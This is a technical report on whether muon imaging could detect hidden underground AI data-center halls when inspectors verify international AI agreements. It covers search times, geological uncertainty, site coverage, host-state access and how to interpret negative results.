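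Muons also made up only a small part of the image. In the simulations, neutrons accounted for about 45 percent of the shadow, pions for 30 percent and muons for 20 percent. Neutrons and pions would not get through tens of metres of rock. The experiment shows that a laser can produce a useful burst of penetrating particles, but it is weak evidence about imaging underground.

Dobre, Ghenuche and colleagues at ELI-NP, a laser laboratory in Romania, reported a cleaner muon image in *Imaging with GeV muons produced via laser-wakefield-accelerated electrons* (2026). They put much more shielding between the source and the detector, including 40 cm of lead, 1.6 m of polyethylene and paraffin, and a 2 m concrete wall. Muons needed at least 1.5 GeV to get through. The detector was in a van outside, with a lead block 20 by 25 by 100 cm in front of it, 23 m from the source. Over 30 laser pulses, the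 block reduced the signal by about 26 percent, and its shadow was 22.5 to 25 cm wide, close to its true size.

In the group's simulations, muons accounted for 87 percent of the energy deposited in the detector at a similar distance, and the shadow did not appear when the muons were left out. This is good evidence that muons formed the image, although the block was equivalent to only about 1 m of rock. The muons had energies of up to 6 or 7 GeV, enough to penetrate 12 or 13 m of rock at most.

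Both groups are far from DARPA's targets. Zhu and colleagues estimate that their best shots produced 36,000 to 47,000 muons and a typical beam 5,000 to 6,500, compared with the program's minimum of 1 million. Reaching 100 GeV would require electrons with at least ten times the energy of today's best. Zhu and colleagues consider that feasible, and they expect future lasers to fire a thousand times a second, which would give 30 million times the natural flux near the horizon if every shot were as good as their best ones. The Romanian laser can fire at most once a minute. Both groups used lasers that fill part of a building, and only the detectors were in vehicles.

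Muon beams also spread out. At ELI-NP the beam was 4.5 m wide at 20 m from the source and 6.4 m wide at 29 m. If it kept spreading at the same angle, it would be more than 20 m wide at 100 m, with about 4% as many muons per square metre as at 20 m, before counting losses in rock. More energetic muons should spread less.

### The detector on the far side

Even with a more powerful beam, inspectors could not keep all their equipment on the surface. Muons pass through a cavity instead of bouncing off it as sound does, so the detector must be on the far side of the target from the source. In both laser experiments, the lead stood between the source and the detector. If a source on the surface pointed down at a buried hall, the detector would have to be below the hall to record the muons.

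For a hall 50 m below flat ground, the source could point down at 45° towards a detector in a borehole 60 m deep on the other side. The muons would have to cross about 85 m of rock, which takes roughly 50 GeV. Cosmic-ray muons already travel along the same line at no cost, but a borehole detector is small and might need months to record enough of them. The beam could shorten that time.

An artificial source would also allow horizontal imaging below a plain, which is impossible with cosmic rays. With the source in a shaft on one side of a site and a detector in a shaft on the other, muons could cross the ground at the level of the hall. They would need about 35 GeV to cross 60 m of rock. But the source would have to fit in its shaft, and the inspectors would need two deep shafts instead of one.

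The beam's energy would also have to suit the thickness of the rock. If every muon started with 100 GeV and had only 50 m of rock to cross, nearly all of them would arrive whether or not there was a hall in the way, so counting them would not reveal the hall. The operators could use a range of energies so that the rock stopped some of the muons, as it does with cosmic rays, or measure how much energy each muon had left. Measuring the remaining energy would be difficult with present detectors, because all the muons in a pulse arrive almost together. At ELI-NP the physicists recorded the combined signal in each scintillator bar instead of following individual tracks, and they had not yet fully measured the detector's response to such intense bursts.

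## How long a search for a buried hall would take

The size of a buried hall and the thickness of rock above a detector beneath it are enough to estimate how long the detector would need to find the hall. Suppose the hall is 20 m high, 20 m wide and 60 m long, and the detector is 50 m below its floor. The ground above the detector, including the hall, is 100, 200 or 400 m thick.

### How much computing would fit in the hall

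The hypothetical hall has 1,200 m² of floor on each level. The standard halls at Lefdal, a data center in a Norwegian mine, are 12 m high, have up to 800 m² of computer space per floor and supply 10 to 15 MW each, according to BeBeez. At the same power per square metre, this hall would hold 15 to 22 MW of computing equipment. In slides from March 2026, Lefdal Mine Datacenter describes a two-storey design with 10 MW of liquid-cooled computing on the lower floor and offices and storage above.

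Data centers on the surface have less capacity per square metre. The main building of Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, covers about 73,000 m² according to Epoch AI, a research group. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives its published capacity as 300 MW, or about 4 kW per square metre. Two buildings planned in Virginia, described in Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand*, would have about 3.4 kW per square metre. At these densities, one floor of the hall would hold 4 to 5 MW, and three floors 12 to 15 MW.

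A reasonable estimate of the hall's power use is therefore 10 to 20 MW. Colossus has 200,000 AI chips for its 300 MW, so the hall might hold 7,000 to 13,000, far fewer than a leading AI company uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates 147 MW for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about ten times as much as the hall. A state that wanted to hide computing on that scale would need many such halls, and inspectors would have to find only one.

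### From the hall to a muon count

The first step is to calculate how much the hall lowers the energy a muon needs to get through the rock. In solid standard rock, a muon coming straight down needs at least 62 GeV to cross 100 m, 134 GeV to cross 200 m and 307 GeV to cross 400 m. Based on the energy-loss figures of Reichenbacher and de Jong, a muon near these thresholds loses about 0.67, 0.76 and 0.95 GeV per metre respectively. The hall removes 20 m of rock from the path, so the thresholds fall by 13, 15 and 19 GeV, to 49, 119 and 288 GeV.

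The second step is to count the muons above each threshold. The spectrum that Bogdanova and colleagues fitted for shallow depths is more suitable for this than Gaisser's formula. For muons from directly overhead, it is

Φ = 18/(E + 145) × (E + 2.7)^(−2.7)

where E is in GeV and Φ is the number of muons per square centimetre per second per steradian per GeV. Adding up this spectrum from the higher thresholds gives intensities of 2.9, 0.57 and 0.082 muons per square centimetre per steradian per day through solid rock. Starting from the lower thresholds instead raises the intensities by 62, 31 and 17 percent.

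The third step is to choose a viewing cell, the patch of sky over which the detector adds up its muons. A cell of 0.04 steradians is a square about 11.5° across. At the hall's ceiling, 70 m above the detector, the cell is 14 m wide. The hall is 20 m wide, so every muon in a cell aimed at the middle of the hall crosses the hall's full height.

A 1 m² (10,000 cm²) detector has an acceptance of 10,000 × 0.04 = 400 cm² sr in this cell. Under 100 m of solid rock, it would record 2.9 × 400 = 1,160 muons a day. The hall would increase that count by 62 percent, or about 720 muons a day.

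The last step uses the feasibility condition. If N is the daily count through solid rock and ΔN is the daily number of extra muons, the time to reach five sigma in days is

t = 25 × N / (ΔN)²

For 100 m this gives 25 × 1,160 / 720² = 0.056 days, or 1.3 hours. A 200 cm² borehole detector has an acceptance of 8 cm² sr, a fiftieth as much, so it takes 50 times as long.

| Total thickness | Muons a day through solid rock (1 m²) | Extra muons a day | Excess | Five sigma with 1 m² | Five sigma with 200 cm² |
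|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1,160 | 720 | 62% | 1.3 hours | 2.8 days |
| 200 m | 228 | 70 | 31% | 1.2 days | 8 weeks |
| 400 m | 33 | 5.5 | 17% | 27 days | 3.7 years |

The search time rises steeply with depth. Going from 100 to 400 m reduces the number of muons by a factor of 35. It also makes the hall a smaller part of their path, which reduces the excess by a factor of nearly four, and the search time is inversely proportional to the square of the excess.

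Measurements in the Finnish mine where Enqvist and colleagues worked support the count for 400 m. *Evidence for Anomalies in Muon-Induced Neutron Emissions from Pb* (2025) reports 1,210 muons per square metre per day under the equivalent of 1,166 metres of water, slightly more than 400 m of standard rock. The same calculation, summed over all directions, gives about 1,100 at that depth.

### Halls that chance would hide

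At the times in the table, the expected excess is exactly five sigma. The actual excess would fall below that in about half of searches, and an inspector who required five sigma would then miss the hall. For a 95 percent chance of detecting it, the inspector would need to count for about twice as long. That means nearly three hours under 100 m and about 50 days under 400 m.

The hall's height matters even more. A hall 12 m high, like those at Lefdal, would raise the count by 32 percent under 100 m and just under 10 percent under 400 m. To reach five sigma, a 1 m² detector would need about 5 hours under 100 m and about 80 days under 400 m, three to four times as long as for the taller hall.

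Looking at a larger part of the hall at once would save time. Muons that cross both the ceiling and the floor would reach a detector 50 m below the hall from a solid angle of about 0.22 steradians, or between five and six cells. Adding these cells together would cut the exposure under 400 m from 27 days to about five or six. But the inspectors would not know where the hall was or which way it ran, so they would have to try many groupings of cells, and each attempt would add another chance of a false alarm.

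### The borehole detector's blind spot

The 200 cm² figure is only approximate for a real borehole detector, because the area it presents to muons depends on their direction. The detector designed by Arratia and colleagues is a tall column that cannot measure muons within 5° of the vertical. At a distance of 50 m, this blind spot is less than 9 m wide, so most of a hall directly overhead would remain visible.

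The column presents a larger area to slanting muons because they strike its long sides, about 220 cm² at 30° from the vertical and about 300 cm² at 45°. Slanting muons are scarcer, though, and the larger area only partly makes up for this. Under 100 m of ground, the detector would need 3.4 days to reach five sigma on a hall at 30° and 3.7 days at 45°, compared with the 2.8 days in the table.

Under 400 m, a single borehole detector would take 3.7 years, which is far too slow. Ten detectors in the same hole would cut that to about four and a half months. At 140 cm each, they would occupy 14 m of the hole.

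### How much void the geology can hide

Counting muons for longer would not correct a wrong assumption about the rock's density. A 5 percent error in that density hides 5 m of void in 100 m of rock, 10 m in 200 m and 20 m in 400 m.

At a depth of 100 m, the hall is four times as high as the tallest void that the error could hide. At 400 m, the two heights are equal, so the inspectors could not tell from the detector's count alone whether there was a hall.

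The density error becomes the main problem after the first day of the 27-day exposure. Under 400 m, a 1 m² detector records about 35 muons per cell that day, with a chance variation of 17 percent. A 5 percent density error changes the count by the same amount. Counting for the other 26 days would measure the excess more precisely but would not show whether a hall or the density error caused it.

An error of 5 percent is fairly high for a well-studied site, but realistic. *Cosmic ray muons in laboratories deep underground* (Woodley and Piro, 2024) lists the average rock density at 11 laboratories. The stated uncertainty is below 2 percent at five of them, about 4 percent at a former gold mine in South Dakota and about 9 percent at a salt mine in New Mexico. Woodley and Piro found no published uncertainty for the other four. Physicists have worked at many of these sites for years, whereas inspectors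 might know little about the ground under a newly declared site.

Even the thickness of the rock can be uncertain. For one level of the Soudan mine in Minnesota, Woodley and Piro found published depths ranging from 690 to 780 m. In the Finnish mine, the 400 m level lies beneath an open pit nearly 100 m deep and partly filled with loose rock and sand. Enqvist and colleagues therefore had to calculate the effective overburden by simulation. They got 980 metres of water equivalent, compared with 1,140 for solid rock at the mine's average density. The difference equals 56 m of missing rock, almost three times the height of the hall.

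Two smaller errors come from the physics of the muons. Tables of how strongly different rocks slow muons by ionisation are incomplete, and Woodley and Piro estimate that this adds an error of at least 10 percent to most predicted intensities. Under 400 m of rock, a 10 percent error in intensity is equivalent to an error of about 13 m in the rock's thickness. Uncertainty in the number of muons reaching the surface changes the predicted count at the shallower laboratories by only about 2 percent, which is equivalent to less than 3 m of rock at the same depth.

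### Comparing the hall with the rock beside it

Inspectors could avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing cells with one another instead of with a prediction, because a general density error affects every cell. From 50 m below, the hall's floor covers about a fifth of a view that extends 45° from the vertical, which leaves plenty of solid rock for comparison.

The comparison would fail if the rock above one group of cells were lighter than the rock above its neighbours. At the South Dakota mine, rock densities range from 2.43 to 3.26 g/cm³. To imitate a hall 20 m high there, the lightest rock would have to replace about 70 m of the densest in one column but not in those around it. A steep boundary between two types of rock or a fault zone full of broken rock could cause such a difference, but flat layers could not, because they would affect all the columns. Cores from the inspectors' own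 boreholes would help to identify these boundaries and fault zones.

This makes 400 m much less hopeless than the density error alone suggests, provided the excess has sharp edges and appears at the same depth from two or more positions.

### Covering a site 500 m square

A single detector can search only the ground within its view. If it views the sky up to an angle θ from the vertical, it covers a circle at the level of the hall's floor with a radius of

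r = h × tan θ

where h is the height of that floor above the detector. With h = 50 m and θ = 45°, the radius is 50 m and the circle covers about 7,850 m². The site covers 250,000 m², or 32 times as much.

Thirty-two detectors would leave gaps, because circles must overlap to cover an area completely. On a square grid, the detectors can be at most r√2 apart, or about 71 m. Seven rows of seven, or 49 positions, cover the site almost exactly.

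Spacing the detectors 100 m apart, so that the circles only touch, would save time by requiring only 25 positions, but it would leave 21 percent of the site outside every circle. The hall could fit between four detectors with nine-tenths of its floor out of view. The most slanted lines would still pass through the upper part of the hall, but the excess would be weaker and harder to interpret.

A hall at the edge of a circle takes longer to detect than one overhead. At 45°, the muon intensity under 100 m of ground is half its overhead value, and a flat detector presents only 71 percent of its area to muons from that direction. Together, these two effects raise the time needed to reach five sigma from 1.3 to 3.8 hours. One detector moved through all 49 positions would need about eight days of counting, plus the time to move it.

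That estimate assumes that the muons travel along the length of the hall and can cross about 28 m of empty space at a slant. If the hall lies across their path, they pass through its corners and cross only 14 m on average. Halving the distance through the void can quadruple the exposure time, to about 15 hours at each position and a month for the whole site. Inspectors who did not know the hall's orientation would have to allow for the longer time.

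The more cells a survey contains, the stronger an excess the inspectors should require. The view from each position contains 46 cells, so a survey from 49 positions contains about 2,250. Chance alone would produce about three false alarms per survey at three sigma, but only about one in every 14 surveys at four sigma. Inspectors who could return to check a suspicious result might therefore accept four sigma, which would cut the exposure by about a third.

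### Fewer, deeper detectors

Deeper detectors have a wider view, so the site needs fewer of them, but fewer muons reach each one and the hall fills a smaller part of its view. The table compares three detector depths for a hall whose floor is 50 m below the surface. The exposures are for a hall lying lengthwise at the edge of the view, and the cells are smaller where the hall fills less than 0.04 steradians.

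| Depth of detectors | Positions | Total length of boreholes | Time at each position with 1 m² | Time at each position with a borehole detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 49 | 4.9 km | 4 hours | 4 days |
| 200 m | 9 | 1.8 km | 9 days | 7 months |
| 400 m | 1 | 0.4 km | about 3 years | more than 60 years |

At a depth of 400 m, one detector could view almost the whole site, but it would be 350 m below the hall. The hall would fill less than 0.01 steradians if directly overhead and about 0.003 at the edge of the view. The detector would record less than one muon a day from that patch of sky.

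The detectors at 100 m would give the quickest result for a hall at this depth, if the inspectors could reach enough positions. A 1 m² detector does not fit down a borehole, so it would require tunnels or shafts. Borehole detectors would need 49 holes, and the search would take about six months with one detector or about three weeks with ten.

A borehole detector can also use a wider view, because its long sides face the slanting muons. Widening the view from 45 to 60° increases the radius of the circle it covers from 50 to 87 m, which reduces the number of holes from 49 to about 16 but increases the time needed at each from four days to about eight. This would be worthwhile if drilling cost more than waiting. However, muons that far from vertical would pass through only a short stretch of a hall that lay across their path.

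The spacing in the table works only for halls at least 50 m above the detectors. If a hall's floor were 80 m below the surface, detectors at a depth of 100 m would be only 20 m beneath it, and the circle each one covers at that level would have a radius of 20 m. With the detectors 71 m apart, most of the site at that level would be out of view. A grid at 100 m therefore covers the top 50 m of ground thoroughly but the next 50 m only in patches.

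### A hall under a flat site

Under flat ground, the detectors have to be underground, but they do not have to be under the site itself. Inspectors could put them in a shaft outside the fence and view the hall at a slant. If the hall's floor is D metres below the surface and s metres away horizontally, the thickness of ground along the line of sight is

L = D/cos θ + s/sin θ

For a hall 50 m down in the middle of the site, 250 m from the fence, the path L is shortest, at about 390 m, when the angle is 60°, which requires a detector about 195 m deep. The path would be longer for a shallower detector, which would view the hall at a flatter angle, and also for a deeper one, which would have more rock above it.

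A 1 m² detector tilted towards the hall would take roughly six weeks to reach five sigma if the hall pointed towards it and eleven weeks if the hall lay side-on. The geology would be a more serious obstacle than the exposure time. A 5 percent density error over 390 m of rock could hide about 20 m of void, and muons crossing the hall from the side would pass through only about 15 m of it on average. A single shaft outside the fence would therefore produce weak evidence, although shafts on two or three sides could show whether the muon excesses measured from each crossed at the same place.

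### A hall inside a mountain

Companies already build data centers inside hills. The South China Morning Post reported that Tencent's site in Guizhou, in southern China, includes more than 30,000 m² of tunnels in a hill 100 m high. That is as much floor area as 25 of the hypothetical halls. At such sites, inspectors might avoid drilling by putting detectors on the hillside, as volcanologists do.

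Suppose that a detector on the slope is 95 m lower than the hall and 230 m to one side. It views the hall at 68° from the vertical, through 500 m of rock in all. For a similar line of sight through a crater on Etna, Lesparre and colleagues calculated an intensity of 0.085 muons per square centimetre per steradian per day. From 250 m away, the long side of the hall fills about 0.018 steradians. A 1 m² detector facing it would record

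10,000 × 0.018 × 0.085 ≈ 15 muons a day

A muon crossing the hall's width would pass through about 22 m of empty space, or 4 percent of its path. This would raise the count by about 13 percent, or two muons a day, so a five-sigma detection would take about three months. The true time would be somewhat longer, because some muons would pass through the floor or ceiling and not cross the full width.

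A density error of 5 percent over 500 m could hide 25 m of void, more than the width of the hall. Muons that scatter off the slope into the detector would also raise the muon count, as a void does. It would take two or three detectors around the mountain to show that an excess came from one place inside it.

The hillside position also works only if the ground falls well below the level of the hall. Builders often drive tunnels straight into a hill from its foot, which puts the hall's floor level with the ground outside. If the hall is 150 m into the hill, its ceiling is less than 8° above the horizontal, seen from the foot of the slope. Muon images at Fukushima were unreliable below about 7 or 8°, so a detector at the foot of the slope would probably miss the hall.

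The declared tunnels would often be better places for detectors. Inside a hill 100 m high, a detector on the floor of a declared hall would have no more than about 100 m of rock above it and could find another hall 50 m higher within hours. Lefdal's layout would suit such a survey. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* describes 14 "streets" of computers connected by a 300 m avenue. Under 100 m of rock, measurements at five positions along a similar avenue would cover a strip about 70 m wide, 50 m above the avenue. Finding a hall that lay lengthwise would take less than a day of counting in total. The survey would not detect anything beneath the avenue.

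### A hall below every detector

A muon detector cannot find a hall that lies deeper than the lowest place inspectors can reach. If the deepest borehole ends at 400 m and the ceiling of the hall is at 420 m, none of the muons the inspectors record have passed through the hall.

Drilling deeper moves this limit but makes each measurement slower. With 800 m of ground above a 1 m² detector, about three muons a day would arrive in a cell of 0.04 steradians. A hall 20 m high, 50 m above the detector, would raise that count by about 10 percent, and detecting it at five sigma would take about two years. A 5 percent error in the estimated density of the ground would be enough to hide a void 40 m high, twice the height of the hall.

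A hall slightly higher than the detector could be almost as hard to find as one below it. Suppose a detector is 100 m below flat ground and the middle of a hall is 10 m higher and 50 m to one side. The line of sight rises at only 11° and crosses more than 500 m of ground before it reaches the sky. The detector would have to be almost directly beneath the hall to view it through about 100 m of ground. Inspectors searching down to a given depth would therefore need detectors well below that depth, or many more detector positions just below it.

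## Access, trust and the meaning of a negative result

The searches timed in the previous section would require a state to let foreign inspectors drill beneath its data centers and leave detectors there for days or months. States might accept this as part of an agreement on AI, because the agreement would mean little if any of them could train forbidden systems in secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into two tasks, checking that states use their declared computing as they say they do, and checking that no state has large amounts of undeclared computing, either at a secret site or inside a known data center. A state intent on cheating will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

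The search for hidden sites may well be the weakest part. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that this search is the first check likely to fail as violations require less computing. They estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips have unknown owners. Satellites can find most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips by their cooling equipment, but even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice if a state hides them. The buried hall in the previous section would hold 7,000 to 13,000 chips.

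Underground sites are more practical than underwater ones because technicians can reach the hardware. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite a 54-day training run at Meta in which 16,384 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. They consider mines and excavated cavities more likely hiding places than the seabed, and ordinary-looking industrial buildings easier still to use. A hall beneath a declared data center would also benefit from the site's existing reason for staff, deliveries and power lines. At a 300 MW site, a hidden hall using 10 to 20 MW would add only 3 to 7 percent to the power use and waste heat.

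A search of the published proposals found none that mentions muon imaging. The closest is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which lists geophysical sensing as a way to detect underground construction. It is the only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared that lists such a method. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to reveal more than searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and many small data centers could train a model together.

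### What the host would have to grant

Mining companies already put muon detectors underground to look for ore, as Scientific American's *Mining companies are using cosmic rays to find critical minerals* describes. They accept the disruption because they want a map of the ore, whereas a host state would accept it mainly to reassure its rivals.

The inspectors would first need a shaft or borehole that reached well below the level of any suspected hall. Drilling under a working data center could damage cables or foundations, so the host would want to approve each position. This would give the host some control over which parts of the site the inspectors could search.

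They would also need days to months of counting, depending on depth and detector size. Inspectors have stayed at sites much longer than that. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years under a 1987 treaty, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Muon detectors would be less of a burden, because inspectors could install them, leave, and return to check them.

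Power would rarely be an obstacle, since the electronic detectors at the Great Pyramid drew 35 to 300 watts each. The inspectors would have to run each detector under the open sky, preferably before and after the search, to measure its sensitivity in every direction.

Accurate terrain and building data would be harder to obtain, because the host would supply much of it. Satellite images of data centers in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates did not match what the companies had announced. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that official timelines, permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own. Inspectors could measure the terrain themselves, but they would need access to a building to estimate its weight.

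A false map could hide a hall completely. Digging out the hall described in the previous section would remove about 64,000 tonnes of rock. If the host piled that rock directly above the hall, a muon coming straight down would cross as much matter as before, and the count would match the prediction from a map that left out the pile. The pile would be at least 20 m high, so an aerial survey would easily reveal it. A second detector to one side would also help, because its lines of sight through the hall would miss much of the pile.

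The agreement would have to grant all this in advance. Teague and colleagues argue that underwater drones and other intrusive sensors would need express permission in the text, and the same is surely true of boreholes. They add that refusing such a clause would attract suspicion, but a refusal would be only weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a state might have legitimate secrets to protect. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), facilities important to national security might have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, even though other states might most want to drill there.

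### Protecting the host's legitimate secrets

A muon image can show large rooms, shafts and thick walls, but not what a chip is computing. Revealing this layout may not matter much for a commercial data center, but at a military site the position of a bunker could help an enemy plan an attack.

Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the severity of this conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant detail the method reveals, and what other states already know from spying. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his regime protected itself.

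Inspectors could limit the detail by agreeing to record muons only in broad patches of sky. Patches 14 m wide at the hall's ceiling, as in the previous section, would reveal the hall but be too wide to show the shape of most offices and corridors.

A stricter option is to hide the image altogether. The IAEA survey describes software from Canadian Nuclear Laboratories that compares muon data from a closed container with reference data and shows the operator only a red or green light. In 2019 the laboratories tested the approach on a mock warhead, a tungsten cube inside steel shielding, and detected the dense core within a few hours.

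This would be harder at a data center. The laboratories could record reference data from a container without the dense object, but nobody can measure the same ground without the suspected hall. Inspectors would have to rely on a simulation, like the ones that produced false chambers in Khafre's pyramid. If they saw only a red light, they could not tell a hall from a mistake in the terrain map. A better compromise might be to give them the counts for most directions and let the host black out a few that cross declared sensitive rooms. The inspectors would then have to count any space crossed only by those blacked-out directions as unsearched.

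Nuclear inspectors face the same conflict. Under the Additional Protocols, which give the IAEA wider rights of inspection, a state can ask for "managed access" and restrict what inspectors see to protect sensitive or commercial information. The state must still let inspectors do enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Keeping the data authentic

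The inspectors would worry that the host might alter the detector or its data while they were away. Blocking the muons would be difficult. Under 100 m of rock, the hall raises the count by 62 percent, and cancelling that increase would take about 5 m of lead or more. Altering the data would be much easier, because a program that discarded 38 percent of the muons recorded from the direction of the hall would remove the excess.

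The IAEA protects its own monitoring with seals, always-on cameras and data transmission, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note. A seal shows that someone has opened a box, though it does not prevent it. For muon imaging, the inspectors could seal the detector, have it digitally sign each record before the data leave the box, and put a camera at the top of the borehole. Turning the detector partway through the exposure would provide another check, because an instrument fault would move to a different part of the sky but a real hall would not.

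The host, in turn, would fear that a foreign instrument contained a hidden microphone or transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the devices that would monitor AI chips. Inspectors and host could do the same with muon detectors, which are much simpler. The inspectors could bring several identical detectors and let the host pick one at random to take apart.

### Checking a building against its declared design

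The IAEA already looks for hidden rooms at nuclear sites, mostly without geophysics. The state supplies the facility's design, and inspectors check it on site, including during construction, to make sure there are no secret rooms or pipes. The agency calls this design information verification. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for data centers, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposes that inspectors also monitor the exits of rooms and buildings during inspections to find chips hidden in secret rooms.

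At a new data center, these checks would be better than muon imaging. An inspector who sees the excavation before the builders pour the floor can rule out in an afternoon any hall beneath it, except one that the state later reaches by tunnel. Muons would be more useful at sites that existed before the agreement, where finished walls hide the rock. Inspectors would compare the image with drawings, as at Fukushima, but they could not assume the drawings were correct.

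The IAEA's history also shows the risk of concentrating on declared sites. Baker notes that its earlier system, which did this, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. States then strengthened the system, and the Additional Protocols made it politically easier to inspect suspect sites. Baker found no known major failures under the stronger system. A muon survey beneath every declared data center would repeat the mistake if nobody was also looking elsewhere.

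### Muons in nuclear safeguards

Physicists have studied using muons in nuclear inspections, mainly to check sealed casks of spent fuel. The casks' iron or concrete walls block most of the radiation that inspectors would normally measure. If the seals and cameras fail and the inspectors lose track of a cask, they cannot check its contents precisely enough without opening it. One cask can hold several times the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb.

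Simulations suggest that detectors surrounding a cask could reveal missing fuel assemblies in less than two days. Real tests are much less advanced. In one, muons scattered less in a cask with several assemblies missing than they would in a full cask, but the difference was only 2.3 sigma. In another, a small prototype beside a loaded cask tracked muons despite the cask's radiation. Telling fuel from steel dummies of the same mass would be harder than detecting missing assemblies.

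Los Alamos has studied how to count the warheads inside a submarine's missiles. The method tracks each incoming muon and detects any neutrons the muon knocks out of uranium or plutonium. In an experiment with low-enriched uranium behind 2.5 cm of steel, about a day of measurement produced an image sharp enough to count warheads but too blurred to reveal their design.

Most of this work uses scattering or neutrons to find dense material, so it provides little direct evidence about finding voids in rock. A closer parallel would be an underground repository for nuclear waste, where inspectors might want to know whether someone was tunnelling towards the fuel. The safeguards chapter of the IAEA survey does not discuss repositories. Purdue University's *AI brings a new tool to nuclear hide-and-seek* mentions them only to suggest that better tracking of spent fuel might eventually help bring them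 into operation.

### How much a negative result lowers the risk

Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily show that it has something but has great difficulty showing that it does not. A muon survey can help with this, by an amount that can be calculated, provided that its negative result is reported with the size of void and the volume it applies to.

Suppose inspectors believe, before a survey, that a site has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden hall. Their detectors cover 60 percent of the volume where a hall could be, and would find 95 percent of the halls in that part. Out of 1,000 such sites, 100 would have halls, and the surveys would find 57 of them and miss 43. With the 900 sites that have no hall, that makes 943 negative results, of which 43, or about 4.6 percent, would be wrong.

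In general, if p is the chance beforehand, c the share of the volume covered and s the sensitivity there, the chance of a hall after a negative result is

p(1 − cs)/(1 − pcs)

The table gives the results for a starting chance of 10 percent.

| Share of volume covered | 80% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity | 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
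| 90% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Coverage matters much more than sensitivity here. Even a perfect detector covering 60 percent of the volume would leave a 4.3 percent chance of a hall, because the hall could be in the other 40 percent. Inspectors who have reached 95 percent sensitivity should therefore use any extra time to measure from new positions. Coverage is measured by volume, so a survey that spans the whole width of a site but only the top half of the relevant ground covers 50 percent.

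The calculation assumes the hall is equally likely to be anywhere in the volume. If the state knew where the detectors would go, it could dig outside their view, and a negative result would leave the chance at 10 percent. The inspectors should therefore choose positions at random and announce them only when they are ready to drill. By then, the state could not move an existing hall.

Small risks also add up across a country. With ten independent sites, each with a 10 percent chance of a hall, the chance of at least one hall is 65 percent. After negative results at all ten, with 60 percent coverage and 95 percent sensitivity, that chance is still 37 percent.

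### What to do about an excess

An excess would be ambiguous at first. If inspectors acted on any four-sigma excess in the 49-position survey described in the previous section, chance alone would produce a false alarm about 7 percent of the time. With the same 10 percent starting chance of a hall and 60 percent coverage, the odds of a hall after an alarm would be a little less than even. Unmapped pockets of low-density rock would lower them further.

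The inspectors should next count muons from a second position. A chance excess would almost never reappear where the two lines of sight cross, but a real void such as a cave or an old mine would, and the inspectors would then have to look inside. They could drill a narrow hole and lower a camera, or the host could show them in, which a host with an innocent explanation would probably prefer.

Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation and then investigate further. If doubts remained, they could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause in computing or partial penalties. A second muon survey would fit near the start of this series, but it could take weeks, long enough for the host to remove the chips, so inspectors would need to watch the exits in the meantime. The hall would be much harder to hide, since filling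 it would take at least 1,200 truckloads of rock at 20 cubic metres each.

If inspectors surveyed 50 innocent sites, a 7 percent false-alarm rate would produce three or four alarms, each leading to weeks of further work and possibly a public accusation. These false alarms would also give the host a reason to dismiss a real one later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states have avoided demanding a special inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally, and they propose automatic triggers for AI inspections instead. If a muon excess were one of these triggers, it should have to be detected from at least two positions.

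### Comparing later images with a baseline

Inspectors could avoid many false alarms by making a muon image when the agreement begins and repeating it every few years. Constant errors would largely cancel when the images are compared, as they do at volcanoes. This would help most at depth, where an error in the rock's assumed density can hide a hall.

Each image would need twice the exposure of a single search, or about 54 days for a new hall under 400 m of rock with a 1 m² detector. The inspectors would also have to account for new buildings and changes in groundwater, though the groundwater effect would usually be small. If a tenth of the rock's volume is pore space, a 10 m fall in the water table removes as much mass as a 0.4 m layer of rock.

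A serious weakness of comparing images is that a hall already present in the first one would cancel out too. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, if controls on new chips work, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. The most important halls to find might therefore be the ones a comparison would miss. Inspectors would still have to search the first image for voids, and would face all the uncertainty about the rock. Later images could reveal whether the state had dug a new hall for chips it had kept in storage.

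### Whether to write muon imaging into an agreement

Muon imaging has some advantages for verifying a treaty. It needs no artificial radiation, reveals nothing about a company's models and can reach deeper than ground-penetrating radar. It also images the hall itself, so the state could not escape detection by switching off the chips.

There is also a case for writing boreholes into an agreement before anyone needs them. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly. If an agreement did not mention boreholes, inspectors who suspected a hidden hall would have to negotiate for them with the state they suspected of hiding it.

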